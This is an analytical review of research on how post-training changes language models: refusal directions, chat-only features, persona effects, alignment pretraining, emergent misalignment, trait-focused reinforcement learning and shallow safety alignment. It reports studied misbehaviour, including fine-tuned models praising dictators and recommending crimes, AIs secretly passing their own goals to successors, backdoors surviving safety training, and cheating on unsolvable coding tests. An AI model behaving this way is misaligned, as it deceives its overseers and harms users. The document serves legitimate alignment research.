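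The team then calculated a *refusal direction*, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's direction to the base model made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and removing it almost eliminated refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

Both models were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include refusals by earlier assistants. Kissane and colleagues therefore added LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version explained its moral objections at length. Steering with the base model's own direction often made it claim that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing that direction from the chat version did not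 stop the refusals, but removing the chat version's own direction did. In this case, training appears to have built a partly different mechanism for refusing.

Commenters questioned how pure the newer base models are. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, and the data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model tested, included instructions and text from earlier Qwen models. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, an older model with openly documented data, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. One commenter observed that a base model would probably refuse less often as a "henchman" than as an "assistant". The 48% partly reflects what the prompt implies about the speaker.

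The results of later comparisons also differ between models. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), the OLMo base model rarely refused, but every later checkpoint refused nearly all of the selected harmful prompts. A direction that controls refusal was present after SFT, and removing it had a larger effect at later stages. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction transfers poorly to the post-trained models.

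These results support the view that some models could already refuse before post-training, but not that the mechanism behind refusal was already present in all of them. They don't show whether post-training removes behaviours, because developers want to strengthen refusal.

### Whether a base model can give the assistant's answers

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) compared the answers themselves, using 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as how to manage one's time better. The main pair of models was Llama 2 7B and its chat version.

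They first checked whether the chat model had lost anything useful. For each chat answer, they sampled five base-model answers, and GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer covered. Base answers with content that the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful. One reply to a question about cold medicine, for example, was a fragment of a data file. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly argued for yes or for no, while the chat model usually presented both sides, so its answers were more alike but each covered more of the range of views.

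They then tested whether the base model could produce the chat model's answers. They measured similarity as the number of word stems that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The most successful prompts showed the base model three examples of chat answers with short summaries, then gave it a summary of the chat model's answer to the new question. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base answers had an average similarity to the chat answer of 0.33, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers to the same question. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

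Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment selects a useful part of what the base model can already write, without extending it. This is the most direct support, at the level of whole answers, for the view that alignment adds nothing new, but the test favours the base model in two ways. The base model is given a summary of what to say, and its best answer out of five is compared with the average for chat answers. The models were also small, and the questions concerned information and opinion. A base model that can reproduce an assistant's advice about colds may still behave differently from the assistant under pressure.

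As evidence of removal, the study shows mainly that the chat model dropped unhelpful content, since its prompts didn't ask either model to be a swindler. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) points to a wider loss. It compares base and post-trained models on data about human behaviour and finds that post-training consistently makes them less like people. The gap is wider in newer models, although newer base models resemble people more closely than older ones did. Telling the models about a particular participant didn't improve their predictions for that individual. The result doesn't decide between removal and reweighting, because a model could become less human-like either by losing some human characters or by making them rarer.

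### Features that appear only after post-training

If post-training only reranked characters, a trained model would need few internal features that its base model lacks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, searched for such features in Gemma 2 2B with a *crosscoder*. This is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once, so each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If b and c are the lengths of these two directions, the feature's score is

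½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(b, c)).

A feature scores 0.5 if its length is the same in both models and 1 if its length in the base model is zero. It counts as chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which means its length in the base model is at most a fifth of its length in the chat model.

An earlier version of the method had found 3,176 chat-only features in this pair of models, but many were artifacts. Its training penalised the length of every direction, which could shrink a weak but real base direction to zero. The method could also label a concept chat-only when the base model encoded the same concept through a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues detected these errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length, which largely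 avoided both problems.

Some features still appeared only in the chat model. They responded to false information, to personal questions asked of the model and to several reasons for refusing, and they affected what the model wrote. Marks and colleagues put the share of such features at under 1%.

This is evidence against a strict reading of "nothing new". The additions may be important despite the low percentage, because a few features can control a great deal. In Gemma 2 9B, a single direction controlled nearly all of the base model's refusals. But the new features might extend a character from pretraining rather than create a new one, for instance by giving a helpful consultant a way to answer questions about being an AI. Marks and colleagues say they can't yet distinguish such extensions from learning from scratch.

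They also warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. Researchers would then mostly find reused features, and the evidence for continuity would look stronger than it is. The warning applies to much of the work on persona vectors and the toxic persona, since both start from traits that people can already name and illustrate. A motive that post-training created from scratch might not fit any of those traits.

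### The coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues describe a behavioural difference that is hard to explain as a change in which character is answering. In their test, a user tells the assistant that a coin flip will decide its task. On heads, it must work out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and on tails, it must write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model continues the text from there.

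Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with five tasks that Claude tends to prefer and five that it tends to avoid. They paired each preferred task with each avoided one and wrote two prompts per pair, swapping which task was assigned to heads, for 50 prompts in total. Claude consistently gave the preferred outcome a higher probability, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

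A fair coin's result does not depend on who the assistant is, so neither giving more weight to a kind assistant nor making the assistant kinder should change the model's prediction of it. But post-training changed what the model predicted outside the assistant's replies, which counts against the claim that "only the ranking changes" if the ranking is of candidate assistants.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, or the assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. The model may also have learned to assign higher probability to stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. This last explanation is still a kind of reweighting, but it applies to whole stories, including the parts that no character controls.

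Other continuations show how much of the base model remains after post-training. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a programming file and completed the file. A base model might do the same, which supports the claim that "nothing is removed" for ordinary text. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a heading and the first step of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, even though the text was not a conversation. The number of samples isn't stated, so "always" doesn't set an upper limit on how often the model might continue the instructions, but the suppression clearly extended beyond the assistant's replies.

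### How training changes the effect of a persona

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* tests most directly whether training only turns persona effects up or down. The researchers gave a model two prompts that differed in a single attribute of a described person, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and asked it to choose between answers A and B. They measured the choice in log odds:

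z = log(probability of A) − log(probability of B).

The persona effect is the difference in z between the two prompts. If the model chooses A 80% of the time under the risk-taker prompt and 50% under the cautious-person prompt, z is 1.39 for the first and 0 for the second, so the effect is 1.39.

They measured effects for 57 attributes in seven pairs of base and trained models. On average, the effects in the trained model were between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as in its base model, depending on the pair. The change also varied by attribute. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three question types.

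To see whether the unevenness followed a pattern, the team predicted each trained effect by multiplying the base effect by a number they call a gain. One version used a single gain for all attributes and questions, and the other used a separate gain for each of the 171 combinations. They fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. An improvement of one point in the table means that separate gains reduced squared error by an amount equal to 1% of the total squared size of the trained effects.

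| Model pair | Improvement from separate gains (points) | Typical error with one gain (log odds) | Typical error with separate gains (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 3.10 | 1.054 | 1.010 |
| Tülu 3 | 2.11 | 1.094 | 1.053 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.28 | 3.204 | 3.113 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.13 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3 | 0.87 | 3.271 | 3.218 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.07 | 1.026 | 1.025 |
| OLMo-2 | −0.02 | 1.079 | 1.080 |

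Separate gains did better than a single gain in six of the seven pairs. After the researchers corrected for uncertainty in the fitted gains and for testing seven pairs, the improvement was statistically significant for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, but only the OLMo-3 result passed every further check. An overall change in the trained model's decisiveness could not alone have produced the improvement, because a single gain would capture that change.

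The improvements are small, and both methods still leave large errors. But the OLMo-3 result is evidence against the strict form of "only the ranking changes", in which each character behaves as it did before training. If the same description of a person shifts the model's answers by a different amount after training, and that amount depends on the attribute, then training has changed how the model plays that person.

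For three models, the team also separated the stages of training. They compared the error left by a single gain with the error from assuming that the stage had changed nothing:

| Model | Error left after SFT | Error left after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo-3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

A single gain describes the changes from DPO fairly well but those from SFT badly. In OLMo-3, the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts, so the difference there is unlikely to arise just because smaller changes are easier to describe with one number. The persona-vector study's claim that post-training only tunes a persona's "volume" therefore fits DPO better than SFT. That study also found that most of the suppression happened during DPO.

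The method can't test whether training adds new persona effects. If an attribute has no effect in the base model, multiplying that effect by any gain still predicts no effect in the trained model. The study also covers only choices between two given answers, in models with seven to nine billion parameters. Most of its attributes, such as age, values and habits, describe ordinary people. Training could change a model's portrayal of a manipulative or malicious person in a different way.

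## Experiments that change the training data or the reward

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can't show which part of training caused the differences, so several teams have changed one part, such as the pretraining text or the reward, and kept the rest the same. If post-training only reorders characters from pretraining, applying the same post-training to base models with different mixes of characters should produce different assistants, and training that puts a new character in the assistant's role should leave the other characters unchanged.

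### Pretraining on different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9B models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most documents about AI removed, about 9% of the total. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's. In further versions, the synthetic documents appeared only at the end of pretraining.

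The team then gave each model 2,671 questions that describe a situation and offer an AI two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. All the models later went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action before and after post-training. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the factor by which post-training multiplied the odds of that choice.

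| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 0.86 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 1.02 |
| Bad AIs throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 0.35 |
| Good AIs throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.40 |
| Bad AIs at the end only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 0.33 |
| Good AIs at the end only | 0.9% | 14.4% | about 19 |

Much of the difference made by pretraining survived post-training. The ordinary model and the one trained throughout on text about good AIs were 35.5 points apart before post-training. Afterwards they were 28.6 points apart, or 81% of the original gap, when the prompt began by telling the model it was an AI assistant. Without that sentence, 61% of the gap remained. On 1,503 other questions that none of the synthetic documents covered, between 58% and 87% of the gap remained, depending on the prompt. This supports selection,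 because identical post-training led to very different assistants.

The rest of the table fits poorly with a simple version of reordering, in which post-training shifts the odds between an aligned and a misaligned assistant by a fixed factor. The last column would then contain the same number throughout, but the numbers differ. The model trained on text about bad AIs throughout pretraining even overtook the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. The mixture formula does allow the factor to vary, since different characters can produce the same rate of bad choices, but then the base model's rate doesn't predict the assistant's.

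It is also unclear how much the documents changed the models' character. The base models scored nearly the same on a test of the Big Five personality traits, and adding fictional stories about virtuous AIs worked much less well than adding documents about specific dilemmas. The models may have learned what AIs do in such dilemmas without acquiring a broader personality. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, so examples about deception and power-seeking might have closed more of the gap. The team didn't test reinforcement learning.

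### Writing a character into the pretraining text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, published in August 2026, adds a known character to pretraining and checks whether it reappears in the assistant. The researchers wrote a constitution, and a model used it to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text. A special marker preceded each comment and, later, each of the assistant's replies. In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained 3B models on 500 billion tokens, then gave them all the same SFT on 300,000 conversations.

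On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 points less often than the ordinary model. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the ordinary model favoured learning and creativity. A model trained on the same comments only at the end of pretraining showed no such improvement on the dilemmas. A character's influence therefore depends on more than the amount of text it wrote. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, however, late documents worked nearly as well as early ones, perhaps because they resembled the test questions more closely.

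The most direct evidence for selection comes from values that the researchers left out of post-training. They removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, trained each model on the rest, and gave it prompts to which that article applied. The model trained with comments from the start still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. The ordinary model, which had never seen the article, never cited it. This result is expected under selection, because when post-training picks out a character, traits that post-training never mentioned come with it.

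The transfer depended on post-training that matched the character. The models improved on the dilemmas when the SFT answers were in the style of the pretraining comments, but most of the improvement vanished with ordinary answers to the same prompts. In an earlier report on 1.7B models, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found that changing the marker before the assistant's replies could also remove the safety benefit, though the marker mattered little in the 3B models. In the persona selection model's terms, the training examples have to be evidence for the intended character rather than a similar one.

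The experiments don't establish the researchers' conclusion that post-training picks the assistant's persona but can't give it values that the model didn't acquire in pretraining. They tested only SFT, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Increasing the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% had little effect on responses to the dilemmas, but those examples were about harmful requests. The ordinary model, whose pretraining data didn't include the constitution, learned to cite articles that post-training included. Citing a value is weaker than holding it, but post-training did add this behaviour.

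### Narrow training with broad effects

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code in 2025. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the bad behaviour on unrelated subjects largely disappeared.

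The control supports the idea that the model infers what kind of person would write the examples. A teacher has a good reason to write insecure code, while someone who slips it unasked into another person's program doesn't. But the contrast doesn't always hold. In Nadaf's own runs with a 14B Qwen model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

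Nadaf also looked for the structure that lets the effects of narrow training spread. Nadaf gave the unmodified model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The resulting differences in activations lay largely along the same few directions in four unrelated domains. Removing these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The shared directions were present before the harmful training and seem to have been necessary for its effect.

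This fits selection, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so there may have been nothing to generalise. The model had already been through post-training, so the structure may not have come from pretraining. In another experiment, the broad effect was larger when a fixed number of bad examples was divided among four domains than when they all came from one. This could be because varied examples are stronger evidence of a bad character, or because they are better material for learning a new general habit.

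Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice from the same fields. Fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

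The web documents' failure to work is easier to explain if the important change is in which character plays the assistant, since a story about a villain gives little evidence about who that is. If training merely made villains more common across everything a model writes, the web documents should have worked too. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about good AIs, which do concern the assistant, changed behaviour but did not protect against emergent misalignment.

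### What happens to the other characters

If training only changes how a model ranks its characters, the model should still be able to play the others as before. Costa and Vicente (2026) tested this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, using four chat models, including GPT-4o. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Every version then answered a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 invented people, ten times per item.

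GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before the extra training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The invented characters also became less consistent. GPT-4o's ten ratings spanned at least four points of the five-point range for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure training, two after secure training and none before. A change in the assistant alone would not explain why the characters' answers to the same question now vary so much between attempts.

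Costa and Vicente checked the models for general damage and found no statistically detectable loss in any of them on a test of general knowledge. All three versions of GPT-4o also answered all 300 simple look-up questions correctly. Costa and Vicente then compared the new assistants with toxic characters played by the original models. The toxic characters scored low on care and fairness, while most of the assistants trained on insecure code still scored high. Replacing the assistant with one of these toxic characters would therefore not reproduce the result.

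This is evidence against the claim that "only the ranking changes", at least for harmful fine-tuning. Part of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general, since the characters' consistency, by the researchers' measure, fell 60% on average after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code. In two Qwen models trained more gently on other harmful data, answers became only slightly more polarised, though consistency still fell by 38% to 47%. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a newly selected character will be, so an incoherent assistant doesn't by itself refute it.

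### Rewarding beneficial traits

Good conduct can spread from narrow training too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. A language model wrote difficult conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, each with its own rubric. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing power.

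The trait-trained model had an average trait score of 0.607 on new conversations, compared with 0.406 for the standard model. It also did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed evaluations of alignment, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, it was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

In another version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, on programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the standard model.

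The team also kept all the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. This did not significantly improve any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward improved seven. So the effect came from what the reward favoured, not from the conversations. This weakens the case for applying pass@k results to character, since rewarding correct answers on the same prompts might have had a very different effect.

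More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. But when the team compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise tests.

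The trained conduct was also harder to undo. An instruction to act as a harmful medical adviser lowered the standard model's average score on health and mental-health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both about equally. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. This lowered scores on three broader alignment evaluations by 0.27 to 0.46 in a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and by 0.07 to 0.16 in the trait-trained model. The team did not run this test on the standard model, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have provided the same protection.

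Reordering can make a model more resistant to a harmful character without removing that character. Suppose a harmful character has a weight of 10% in one model and 1% in another, and a prompt multiplies its odds against all other characters by 20. Its weight rises to 69% in the first model but only 17% in the second. The same push has a smaller effect in the second model because the character started out rarer there, even though training has removed nothing. Distinguishing removal from reordering would require applying pushes of increasing strength and checking whether the harmful character eventually returns with its original behaviour.

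### Selecting a character or building a tendency

Two explanations fit the spread from health to programming. In pretraining text, a person who admits uncertainty about a diagnosis may also tend to report a failed software test honestly. If so, rewarding frankness about health gives more weight to characters who are also honest about software. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may build a tendency that the base model's characters lacked, such as checking every answer for unsupported claims. Because a network uses the same parameters for many subjects, the new tendency could spread just as widely. The health-only experiment shows that frankness about health and honesty about software are connected after training, but not whether they were connected before.

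A comparison with the base model could help to separate these explanations. Researchers would sample many characters from the base model, using varied openings, and test each on health advice and programming. Suppose 20% of the characters give careful health advice, and 60% of these also avoid cheating on software tests, compared with 20% of the others. Overall, 28% of characters would then avoid cheating before training. If health training raised the careful group from 20% to 90% of characters without changing how any character behaves, that share would rise to 56%. It would reach only 60% even if every character came from the careful group. So if the trained model avoided cheating 95% of the time, training must have done more than make characters who give careful health advice more common.

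The same comparison could use all the evaluations at once. If training selects among existing characters, the largest gains should appear on evaluations where the base model's careful health advisers already did much better than its other characters. Large gains where those advisers had no advantage would suggest that training built something new. Nobody has published this comparison for the OpenAI models. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how scores on different alignment evaluations correlate across released OpenAI models and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107. The scores are more correlated than chance would explain, but there is little sign that one good character determines them all.

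### What remains after safety training

The best-known evidence that safety training leaves the base model's behaviour largely in place comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained models began about 96% of their answers with stock refusal phrases. On harmful text, their token probabilities differed from the base models' mainly in the first few positions.

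The Llama base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, and the Gemma base model 85.4%. When the researchers made the answers begin with a refusal, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening more likely. Such training is close to pure reweighting, and it left the rest of a harmful answer nearly as probable as before once the answer had begun.

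Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers don't normally start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, when a model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are few harmful answers for the judge to penalise. When the team added examples in which an answer starts badly and then corrects itself, the effect of training extended further into the answer. The shallowness therefore came from those training recipes, not from a limit on post-training. ProRL also shows that training can change more than an opening, because it kept failing some mathematics problems even when given most of a correct solution.

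Later work still cites such results as evidence that safety training is fragile. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds that backdoors planted by researchers, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, survived SFT, RLHF and training designed to remove them. The paper also cites an argument by Ji and colleagues (2025) that further fine-tuning makes aligned models drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Such drift would be hard to explain if safety training had erased that behaviour.

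Emergent misalignment can persist in a similar way. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless fine-tuning made a misaligned model look normal on general tests, but the model still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the harmful training. This is good evidence that training makes unwanted behaviour less likely without removing it, although the behaviour came from recent fine-tuning and not from pretraining. A test that uses only neutral openings could therefore wrongly suggest that a character has disappeared.

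*Deliberative alignment*, a newer kind of safety training meant to have a deeper effect, teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The model usually learns by imitating such reasoning, sometimes with reinforcement learning afterwards. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six models on reasoning written by seven others, some of which were smaller than the models they taught. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers drew eight answers to each request, many requests that had received an unsafe answer also received safe ones, often more than half the time.

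For each answer, Pathmanathan and Huang then measured how similar the trained model's internal activations were to those of the starting model. The activations tended to be more similar for unsafe answers. Choosing the least similar of eight answers reduced the rate of harmful responses by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning, but it somewhat lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge. They attribute the unsafe answers to behaviour retained from the starting model.

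Similarity to the starting model is weaker evidence of origin than this suggests. Training taught the models to write out reasoning about policy and then refuse, so answers of that kind will differ most from the starting model's, whatever produced the others. The starting models had also already learned to follow instructions, so the retained behaviour may not come from pretraining. When the researchers applied the method to ordinary instruction tuning, including comparisons with pretrained models, it changed the rate of harmful responses by less than 3% on every benchmark. They suggest that the retained uncertainty may result from teaching a model to reason, rather than from post-training in general.
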